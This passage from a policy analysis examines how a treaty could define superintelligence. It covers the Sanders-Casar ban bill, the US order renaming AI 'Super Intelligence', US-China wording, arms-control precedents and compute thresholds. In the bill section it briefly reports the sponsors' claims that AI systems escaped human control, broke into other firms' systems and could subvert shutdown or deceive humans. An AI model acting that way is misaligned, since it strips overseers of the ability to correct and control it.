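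The second part of the Sanders-Casar definition, which refers to a superintelligence that might overthrow or undermine the US government, poses its own problem for a treaty. Other countries would want the same protection, and "undermining" could then mean very different things from one country to another. A government that censors its critics might claim that a chatbot is undermining it by answering political questions freely.

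### Four systems

The table applies each definition to a chess engine, a frontier model of December 2026, a model that matches leading specialists in every cognitive field, and a model that beats every human in every field. The last row gives the meaning of Super Intelligence (SI) in the US executive order, for comparison.

| Definition | Chess engine | Frontier model, December 2026 | Matches experts everywhere | Exceeds everyone everywhere |
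|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | No | No | No | If by far |
| Bostrom (2014) | No | No | If much faster, or in very large numbers | If by a wide margin |
| *Levels of AGI*, top general level | No | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| October 2025 statement | No | No | No | If by a significant margin |
| MIRI's draft treaty | No | Probably not | Unclear | Probably |
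| Sanders-Casar, first part | No | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders-Casar, second part | No | Disputed | Unclear | Probably |
| US order, Super Intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chess engines are easy to classify. Bostrom excludes a chess engine from his definition of superintelligence because it is clever only at chess, and *Levels of AGI* lists the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow.

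The definitions differ most over the model that matches experts in every field. It would transform the economy and might make most researchers replaceable, but a ban based on either Good's definition or the 2025 statement would allow it. This would alarm people who fear recursive self-improvement, because such a model could do AI research as well as the best human researchers and might soon produce the forbidden system. They therefore have a reason to prefer a lower threshold, even if "superintelligence" is an odd name for what it would ban.

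Three of the definitions also require a large margin over humans, through the words "far", "greatly" and "significantly". A model only slightly better than every human at everything might fall outside all three.

### How the US bill reaches AGI

The summary of the Sanders-Casar bill and the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues both use the words "match or exceed". An AGI in the usual sense would therefore meet the first part of the bill's definition of superintelligence, and the bill would ban it.

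The bill's supporters have described superintelligence more narrowly. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, dated 3 September like the summary, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". In a post on X quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders called superintelligence "an artificial mind smarter than any human". These descriptions would exclude a model that only matches human intelligence.

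When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, reporters also wrote that it covered AI that "exceeds" human cognition (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026; Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Both accounts paraphrase the definition, so they don't establish whether the sponsors had dropped "match" or the reporters had shortened the phrase. The answer matters a great deal to AI developers because the summary provides for up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

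OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill. Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the first part of the definition would have covered a commercial product from the start.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who has long called for an AI agency, opposed the proposal the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he wrote that he could see arguments for a temporary pause and considered Sanders's post about the bill defensible. But he thought the proposal itself went too far, and objected that the ban would be permanent and unilateral.

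In November, Del Schlangen argued that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban (*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, Reason, 2026). The bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

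The sponsors' press release gives Schlangen's argument considerable support. It lists "subverting shutdown commands" among the abilities that would make a system illegal. It also describes recent cases in which, according to the sponsors, AI at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped human control and broke into other companies' systems. The sponsors cite these cases as the reason for the bill, but the cases also suggest that some existing models would fall under it.

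The sponsors do not appear to have replied to Schlangen. In September, eight weeks before the article, Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke enthusiastically about possible medical breakthroughs. His remarks leave open whether the definition covers today's general-purpose models. One possible defence is that, according to the summary, the new agency would supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities, including subverting shutdown. This implies that developers could repair some models and keep them. However, the press release lists the ability to subvert shutdown among the things to be banned.

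The bill has not become law, but if it did, it would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. American negotiators would probably start from the bill's definition, and so would ask other countries to give up AGI as well. In the previous section's model, this would increase both the losses from a halt and the gain that a confident state gives up by accepting one.

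### How the US government renamed AI

While Congress was considering how to define superintelligence, President Trump gave nearly the same name to all AI. At the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, he said he would call AI "super intelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. The name was already a term of art, as *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) noted. Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

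On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley Rein (*Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, 2026) explains that statutes and existing regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term unless amended. It also warns that federal vocabulary may diverge from the terms in state laws and international industry standards.

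The order defines Super Intelligence (SI) using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. That section covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This includes chess engines, spam filters and programs that recommend films. The definition doesn't refer to human ability or set a minimum level of performance.

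This definition may be temporary. The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of SI, including possible changes to the legal definition of AI. No draft appears to be public, and it isn't clear whether he met the deadline. In early December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the borrowed definition of SI.

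California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Representative Ted Lieu of California predicted that Congress would use SI only for a frontier language model at or near the level of superintelligence. If Lieu is right, Congress and the executive branch will use SI for very different sets of systems. Giella found federal agencies mixing the old and new terms. For example, a State Department web page describes one programme as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then refers to AI four times.

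Trump himself has used the term in both senses. At the United Nations he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which makes sense as a claim about a future technology but not about existing tools such as spam filters. In December he said the technology "might be too super" at times and needed some care.

### One agreement under two names

Trump and Xi met in Washington two days after the United Nations speech. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term.

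*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes the same dialogue as one on "artificial intelligence (AI)" and the same channel as one for "AI-related incidents". It does not mention super intelligence or any agreement about names. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes the incident channel to both governments but the agreement on the term only to the White House. Xi may have accepted the American usage in English as a courtesy without intending to adopt it at home.

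The US government had not defined SI at the time of the summit either, since the executive order came five days later. The order made the two names equivalent for the US, at least until Congress or Kratsios changes the definition. The choice of name therefore makes little practical difference to the present agreement, and neither name determines which incidents the channel is for.

Translation could make the trouble worse. In English, capital letters and a space distinguish "Super Intelligence" from "superintelligence", but Chinese writing has neither. The usual Chinese word for superintelligence, *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), is also the natural translation of "Super Intelligence", the American name for all AI. Chinese negotiators who read a US proposal on "SI safety" in translation might reasonably think it concerned only machines far beyond human ability.

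### What ambiguity does to an agreement

Diplomats sometimes leave a word vague on purpose, so governments that disagree can sign the same text. The United States and China did this when they established diplomatic relations in 1979. In the English version of their joint communiqué, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese version uses *chengren* (承认), which is closer to "recognises". Each government could present the text at home as consistent with its own policy. The two governments have argued ever since about what the United States conceded.

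Leaving "superintelligence" undefined could help a treaty get signed. A sceptical government could sign believing that the ban covers only a remote possibility, while an alarmed one could sign believing that it covers the next generation of models. Politicians could also announce an agreement before settling whether it includes AGI, a question that might take years to resolve.

A dispute would start when a developer built a system that met one reading of the definition but not the other. The developer's government would call the system legal, and a rival government would call it a breach. In the earlier detection calculation, with δ = 0.9, cheating became worthwhile once the response took seven rounds. If inspectors found a forbidden model after five rounds and the governments then argued for two more about whether it was a superintelligence, that delay would be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

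Vague wording also gives states that intend to comply a reason to push the limits. If each expects the other to use the loosest reading, each has a reason to be first to build the most capable models that reading allows. Both may then end up with models that neither would have accepted when they signed.

The damage depends on how the word is used. In the current US-China dialogue it only sets a topic, which either government can decline to discuss, but in a ban it would determine which projects have to stop. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties offers some help with a treaty in two languages. It presumes that a term has the same meaning in each version and requires interpreters to reconcile differences in light of the treaty's purpose. However, the two sides would disagree about that purpose if one had signed to prevent human extinction and the other to slow down a competitor.

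The American renaming creates a more immediate drafting problem. Under the US government's current definition, a treaty banning "Super Intelligence" would also ban film recommendation systems and spam filters. US negotiators could define the term differently for that treaty alone, as treaties often do, or choose a new term for AI that far exceeds human ability. Either way, they would have to explain at home why the government was banning something with almost the same name as the technology it promotes.

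## How earlier treaties defined weapons that were hard to define

Governments have had to limit things before that they could not define to everyone's satisfaction. They could not simply ban chlorine, because cities use it to clean drinking water. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had to account for weapons that nobody had invented yet. Some of the wording governments agreed on lasted for decades.

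### Banning a purpose

The German army began large-scale gas warfare in 1915 with chlorine, a basic industrial chemical. Phosgene, which killed far more soldiers in that war than chlorine did, is now used to make plastics. A treaty that banned a list of substances would have had to either shut down much of the chemical industry or leave out usable weapons. Chemists could also get around the list by making a new poison.

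The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, avoids this with a general purpose criterion, which bans a material based on its intended use rather than its type. Article II treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. This exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A government with 50 tonnes of nerve agent could not claim the exception for research, because no laboratory needs that much.

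The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which inspectors use to decide where to look. The ban is not limited to these chemicals, so it covers chlorine used as a weapon even though chlorine is on none of the lists. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene.

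The advantage of this design became clear in 2018, when attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent. Novichoks were not on any schedule, but using one to kill somebody was plainly illegal. The parties added them to Schedule 1 the next year. Likewise, the wording did not prevent chlorine attacks on Syrian towns, but when international investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped the gas, nobody could argue that chlorine was outside the convention.

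The list of permitted purposes has caused more trouble. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding more than 800 hostages. Over 120 hostages died, most from the drugs. Whether this was legitimate law enforcement remained in dispute for years. In 2021 the parties decided, with Russia and China voting against, that law enforcement did not cover aerosols of such drugs.

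A similar rule for AI would prohibit any powerful model unless its developer intended it for a permitted use and trained it at a scale consistent with that use. This could work against deliberate misuse, such as building a model to design pathogens. It is less suited to preventing people from losing control of a superintelligence, since the developer may have intended only to cure diseases.

The test of quantity carries over better, at least for specialised systems. Inspectors could reasonably ask why a company that claims to be building a translation service needs 10^27 operations of training compute. But frontier companies say they are building general-purpose models, and almost any quantity is consistent with a purpose that broad. The presumption about oversized training runs in MIRI's draft treaty avoids this problem only by replacing the purpose test with a size limit.

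### Telling one bomber from another

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a common ceiling on their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers in the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II), but they disagreed about what made a weapon "strategic". According to Croker (1980), in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, the Americans meant weapons of intercontinental range, while the Soviets meant any weapon that could hit the other side's homeland, including American aircraft based in Europe.

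The Soviet Tu-22M bomber, which NATO called the Backfire, was hard to place on either side of the American line. Early estimates put its range at up to 5,200 nautical miles, but the first version fell short of this, and later intelligence indicated that the aircraft had only marginal intercontinental ability. It might reach the United States if it refuelled in the air or its crew did not plan to return. American negotiators were reluctant to discuss refuelling, because their own bombers depended on it and they wanted to keep their tanker fleet out of the talks. In 1975 a working group in the US delegation tried to define "heavy bomber". Croker reports that by May the argument had become so bitter that the chief negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, ordered his delegation to stop trying.

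The definition of a heavy bomber mattered because the treaty allowed a combined total of 2,250 missile launchers and heavy bombers from 1981. In November 1978 the Soviet Union had 2,504, not counting any Backfires, so it would have to remove 254. It would have to remove one more for each Backfire that counted as a heavy bomber.

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) lists what counts as a heavy bomber instead of giving a general definition. The list covers four named types, two American and two Soviet; future types that can do the same job "in a manner similar or superior" to those four; and any bomber equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 km. The parties left the criteria for future types to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint US-Soviet body that handled questions about applying the agreements.

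Some aircraft shared an airframe with a heavy bomber but did other work, such as refuelling. The treaty excluded these from the count only if they had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features which showed that they could not carry out a heavy bomber's mission. The lack of a bomb bay might qualify, but a different coat of paint would not. Each side had to be able to check the difference by national technical means, such as satellites. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev bombers in use as tankers and promised to give them such differences within six months of the treaty entering into force. The negotiators also exempted one aircraft by name, the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine version of a listed bomber.

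The Backfire is not in the treaty. The two governments limited it separately, without agreeing on what kind of aircraft it was. Two days before the signing, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev gave President Jimmy Carter a written statement that the Backfire was a medium-range bomber and that the Soviet Union would not give it the ability to reach the United States, by refuelling or any other means. Brezhnev also confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year, or about 195 by the end of 1985, when the treaty was due to expire. Carter replied that the United States was entering the treaty on the basis of these commitments.

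This did not satisfy the treaty's American opponents, who often cited the Backfire in arguing against it. Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the treaty never entered into force. Each government still said it would comply as long as the other did, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. They mostly kept to the numerical limits until late 1986, when the Reagan administration deliberately exceeded one of them. In 1991 the two governments dealt with the Backfire in the same way, with a declaration alongside the START treaty in which the Soviet Union capped how many it would keep.

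An AI agreement could distinguish data centres by functionally related differences. Training a large model on thousands of chips requires very fast connections between them, whereas many services for customers can run on smaller groups of chips. A data centre without the fast connections would be poorly suited to a frontier training run. Unlike a missing bomb bay, this difference can't be seen from above, and the owner could install new cables later. The models themselves are files and have no outward differences.

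The Backfire statement may be the more useful precedent. If two governments could not agree whether a model was a superintelligence, one of them could still promise not to give it certain tools or run more than a set number of copies.

### Defining a weapon by its tests

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range nuclear missiles, because each superpower feared that the other might strike first if it felt safe from retaliation. The treaty did not restrict defences against aircraft. Both kinds of defence use radars and interceptor missiles, so a country could have built a nationwide missile defence and called it air defence.

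The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty made testing part of its definition of an ABM missile. An interceptor counted if a government had built and deployed it for an ABM role or if it was "of a type tested in an ABM mode". The treaty also forbade the parties to test air-defence equipment in that mode. Testing was a useful criterion because few governments would rely for their survival on a defence they had never tested, and the other side could observe the tests from a distance.

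At first the parties had not agreed on what counted as such a test. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), a collection of documents attached to the treaty, includes the American view. This counted, for example, a flight test against a target that moved like a strategic missile, or a flight to an altitude where no aircraft would be. The Soviet Union had not agreed to these examples. In the mid-1970s the Americans saw signs that the Soviets were using an air-defence radar to track ballistic missiles during tests. They raised this in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1975, and the activity stopped soon afterwards.

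The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement* (1978) gave a joint definition. A missile met it if an ABM radar had guided it to intercept a strategic missile, "regardless of whether such intercept was successful or not". A launcher met it if it had launched an ABM interceptor. Early-warning radars and radars used only as test instruments were exempt. The parties also agreed not to test air defences and missile defences at the same time on the same range, which made ambiguous cases rarer. They foresaw interceptors that could work without a radar and agreed to discuss them separately.

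In the 1990s the United States began developing better defences against shorter-range missiles, like the Scuds that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. Russia feared that the Americans would use these against its strategic missiles. In March 1997 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed on the outline of a dividing line, and the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997) gives its main elements. Neither side would test the faster defences against targets that flew faster than 5 km a second or further than 3,500 km, or base such interceptors in space.

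These two limits describe almost the same missile. If air resistance and the Earth's rotation are ignored, the lowest speed v that carries a missile a distance d over the ground is given by

v² = (2GM/R) × s / (1 + s), where s = sin(d / 2R).

Here R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, d / 2R is in radians, and GM/R, which measures the strength of the Earth's gravity at its surface, is about 62.5 km² per second squared. The formula gives about 5.2 km a second for a range of 3,500 km and about 7.2 km a second for an intercontinental flight of 10,000 km. The negotiators therefore set their limit well below the speed of the missiles that the treaty was meant to prevent defenses against.

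The agreements drew a less complete line for interceptors. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that interceptors slower than 3 km per second were exempt from the treaty's limits if they obeyed the target rule. For faster interceptors, each country still had to decide for itself whether they complied. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Agreements on ABM & START Treaties* (1997) records that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the agreements in New York that September.

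The agreements never took effect, although their speed limits were precise and fairly easy to check. By the end of 2001 the US government no longer wanted any limit. It wanted to defend its whole territory against countries such as North Korea, and President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which it did in June 2002.

An AI treaty could similarly forbid developers to test whether a model can, for example, carry out a month of AI research without human help. But a model acquires its abilities in training and keeps them whether or not anyone measures them, whereas an untested interceptor is of doubtful value. A ban on tests could even leave a developer unaware that its model is dangerous.

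### A clause for weapons not yet invented

The ABM Treaty's drafters also worried about weapons that might replace interceptor missiles, such as lasers. They addressed these in a single sentence, Agreed Statement D. If ABM systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, "specific limitations" on them would be "subject to discussion" and would then need the parties' agreement. This is probably the closest precedent for a treaty on superintelligence, since it tried to restrict a technology before anyone had built it.

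The sentence attracted little attention for 11 years. In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which was to explore lasers and other weapons in space. Article V of the treaty banned developing, testing or deploying space-based ABM systems. In October 1985, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced that the ban did not apply to developing and testing systems based on new physical principles.

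This "broad" reading relied on the treaty's definition of an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Its supporters took this as a complete list. Since a space laser was not on it, they argued that the laser was covered only by Statement D, which mentioned deployment but not development or testing, and not by Article V. They also argued that Statement D would have been pointless if the main treaty already covered future technology. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* defended the broad reading on the grounds that the text was at best ambiguous and treated new technologies differently from old ones. It added that, under the narrow reading, researchers could not test space weapons in real conditions.

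Supporters of the narrow reading took the word "currently" to mean that the three components were the examples available in 1972, and that the treaty covered any system that did the same job. On this reading, Article V banned space lasers as well as space-based missiles. Statement D still had a purpose, because the treaty allowed development and testing of fixed, land-based systems, and the statement barred deployment of new kinds without an amendment.

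The narrow reading seems better. The broad reading would have let either country develop and test in space the sort of defence that the treaty existed to prevent, as long as it used a laser instead of a missile. It also conflicted with what the Nixon administration had told the Senate in 1972, the main finding of a long 1987 study by Senator Sam Nunn. But the drafters had made the dispute possible by including "development" and "testing" in one place and leaving them out of another.

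Secretary of State George Shultz eased the dispute within days by promising that SDI would keep to the narrow reading in practice, while maintaining that the broad one was legally correct. From 1987 Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the narrow reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993. The 1997 elements corrected the wording for shorter-range defences. They reused the phrase "other physical principles", but this time the parties undertook not to "develop, test, or deploy" components based on such principles in space.

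Superintelligence might also arrive by a method that negotiators did not expect. A treaty that limited large training runs might not cover a new algorithm that needed a hundredth of the compute. If the treaty's clause for new methods only promised a discussion, a developer could build and test a system using that algorithm before the discussion took place. This matters more for AI than it did for lasers, because building a superintelligence could itself be the catastrophe. An AI version of Statement D would have to cover development and forbid the new method until the parties agreed to allow it. Governments would find that harder to accept, because any one of them could block a discovery that might turn out to be harmless.

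### Leaving the key term undefined

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Its negotiators deliberately left "nuclear explosion" undefined.

Very small experiments were the difficulty. In a nuclear weapon, chemical explosives squeeze plutonium until each fission causes, on average, more than one further fission. If this average, k, is 0.95, the reaction dies out after a total of about 20 fissions for each one that started it. If k is 1.05, the number of fissions in each generation grows about 130-fold over 100 generations. A "subcritical" experiment stays below k = 1, while a "hydronuclear" experiment goes slightly above it for a moment and may release less energy from fission than from the chemical explosives.

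The nuclear powers at first wanted to allow some of these small explosions, but they disagreed about the limit. The United States wanted to permit the equivalent of about 1.8 kg of TNT, while Russia and France suggested ten tons or more. Any limit would also have led to arguments over measuring explosive yield. In August 1995 France and the United States announced support for a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, and the other nuclear powers later accepted it.

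This "zero yield" standard still permits some fission. By the American account, it allows subcritical experiments and forbids anything that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, so the dividing line is k = 1. The standard comes from statements made during the negotiations, not from the treaty text. Russian officials gave their parliament much the same account when it approved the treaty in 2000.

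In May 2019 Robert Ashley, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was probably not observing its nuclear testing moratorium in line with the zero-yield standard. The Russian government denied it. The United States published little evidence, and outsiders could not tell whether it was accusing Russia of secretly breaking a shared standard or of holding a different one. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty could not settle the matter because it had not entered into force, so its inspections were unavailable. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

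The missing definition did less damage than this suggests. When Ashley spoke, neither country had openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. The dispute was about experiments too small to substitute for a full test of a new design, and nobody doubted that the treaty covered full tests.

A treaty that prohibited superintelligence without defining it would rely on a similar common understanding. However, nuclear testing had a sharp physical line at k = 1, even though the diplomats never wrote it down, and no equivalent is known for AI ability. Disputed cases would also matter more, because a model that was arguably not a superintelligence might be worth trillions of dollars, while a hydronuclear experiment is worth little compared with a full nuclear test.

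### Definitions that catch almost nothing

Since 2017 a group of government experts has met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human intervention. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The major military powers disagreed about how precisely the talks needed to define these weapons. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) argued that a working definition was unnecessary because the law of war already regulated all weapons.

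China offered a definition, but Lawfare described its 2018 version as very narrow. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) developed the idea, proposing to ban "unacceptable" weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon would have at least these characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any stage of the task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
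- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

The proposed ban would not have covered a drone that flies to a battlefield, picks out soldiers by itself and kills them, but returns if its operator presses a button. Such a drone lacks the third characteristic because someone can stop it. A drone without the button would still fall outside the ban if it attacked only soldiers, or if its software stayed fixed. Few armies would want a weapon with all five characteristics, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would have required China, or anyone else, to give up almost nothing.

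At a meeting in April 2018, China's delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018).

China's paper cited the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons as a model. That protocol is narrow too, since it covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and allows those used for aiming. But it banned a kind of weapon that a Chinese company had been advertising that same year.

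In the later talks, governments argued about whether to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* objected that keeping it would leave other autonomous weapons completely unregulated. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) kept the word but added that a weapon was not excluded merely because it could be used without killing anyone. The draft described the weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology. In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) warned governments not to weaken or narrow the description.

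On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a description by consensus. It covers a combination of weapons and technology, "operating together", that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening. This is much broader than China's list, because it does not require the weapon to be unstoppable or indiscriminate. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) suggests that it may be too broad. The phrase "operating together" replaced "functionally integrated", and read literally it could include a distant sensor that might pass data to a weapon. The group's chair maintained that the meaning had not changed.

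The governments had agreed on how to describe the weapons but not on what to do about them. On the last day of the September session, American and Russian diplomats pushed through the deletion of several safeguards, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026). The deleted safeguards included requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and that people review targets chosen by AI before an attack. The two countries had each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. Human Rights Watch considered the remaining text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

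The review conference in November had to decide whether to begin those negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaign group's count of 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text changed on the final night. At about two in the morning, it still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write a text, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

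Governments could define superintelligence as narrowly as China defined autonomous weapons, for example as AI that surpasses every human at everything, cannot be stopped and has the goal of destroying humanity. They could then all sign a ban without cancelling any projects. The Geneva talks also suggest that a better definition would not be enough, because the United States and Russia accepted a fairly broad one in September and still refused to negotiate binding rules in November.

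### How the techniques compare

| Technique | Did the parties agree on the concept? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (chemical weapons) | Largely, except on law enforcement | Covered new poisons, but did not stop Syria |
| Observable differences (SALT II) | No | Limits mostly held until 1986, without ratification |
| Testing (ABM Treaty) | Partly, and more fully from 1978 | Held until the United States left in 2002 |
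| Future technology (Statement D) | Apparently, until 1985 | No limits ever agreed under it |
| Undefined term (test ban) | In public statements | Full tests stopped, very small ones in dispute |
| Narrow definition (autonomous weapons) | Not until September 2026 | No binding rule |

SALT II is the clearest case of a treaty that succeeded without agreement on the underlying concept. The negotiators gave up on defining "heavy bomber" but could name four aircraft and count them. The test ban also worked reasonably well without a definition of a nuclear explosion, because any full test was unmistakably one. In both cases, the parties could easily recognise most of what they cared about and argued only about borderline cases. A treaty on superintelligence would start with no recognised examples, so for now negotiators could list only existing things, such as chips, data centres and current models.

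Careful drafting did not preserve agreements that a party no longer wanted. When the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, it abandoned both the vague clause on future weapons and the detailed testing rules. It also dropped the SALT II limits once Reagan decided they no longer served American interests. The chemical weapons definition has lasted longer, partly because most governments still want chemical weapons banned.

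The definitions that adapted best were the ones a standing body could revise. The Standing Consultative Commission turned a loose phrase about testing into a detailed rule six years after the ABM Treaty, and the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichoks to the schedules within two years of the Salisbury attack. AI changes much faster than missile defenses or chemical weapons did. A similar body for AI would probably have to revise its lists every few months, which it could not do if every change needed every member's consent, as in Geneva.

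## Using computing power as a substitute for capability

Negotiators who cannot define a dangerous ability can still limit the computation used to build it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer knows roughly how many operations a planned training run will take, so a government can question or forbid the run before it starts. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought an ideal agreement might approve each project on evidence of its safety, but they chose compute because researchers did not yet understand AI safety well enough.

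### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

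Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a leading open model of 2024 that is now mainly of historical interest, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

This matches Meta's own figure, which Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses as a reference point.

The formula needs rules for what to count. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, also from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations if N counts the parameters in use and 6 × 10^25 if it counts all of them. The smaller figure is right because it reflects the work the chips did. Chips can do more operations a second if each is less precise, so Scher and colleagues count either the raw total or its equivalent at a standard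 precision, whichever is higher. The formula leaves out the later stage in which a reasoning model produces many trial answers and learns from their scores, so a treaty would have to add that separately.

### Thresholds in law

| Law | Training compute | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | A presumption of "systemic risk", with safety evaluations and adversarial testing |
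| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Transparency and incident reporting, a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and penalties of up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Published safety frameworks from the largest developers and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |

None of these laws forbids a training run. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 until its revocation in January 2025, also required only reports. Its threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which its drafters evidently expected to be dangerous at a smaller scale.

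Rahman quotes estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. If the GPT-5 estimate is right, the model was above the European threshold but below the Californian one. GPT-5 also used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to *AI software progress*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had used a smaller model and concentrated on the later stages of training. A threshold set between the compute totals of these two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

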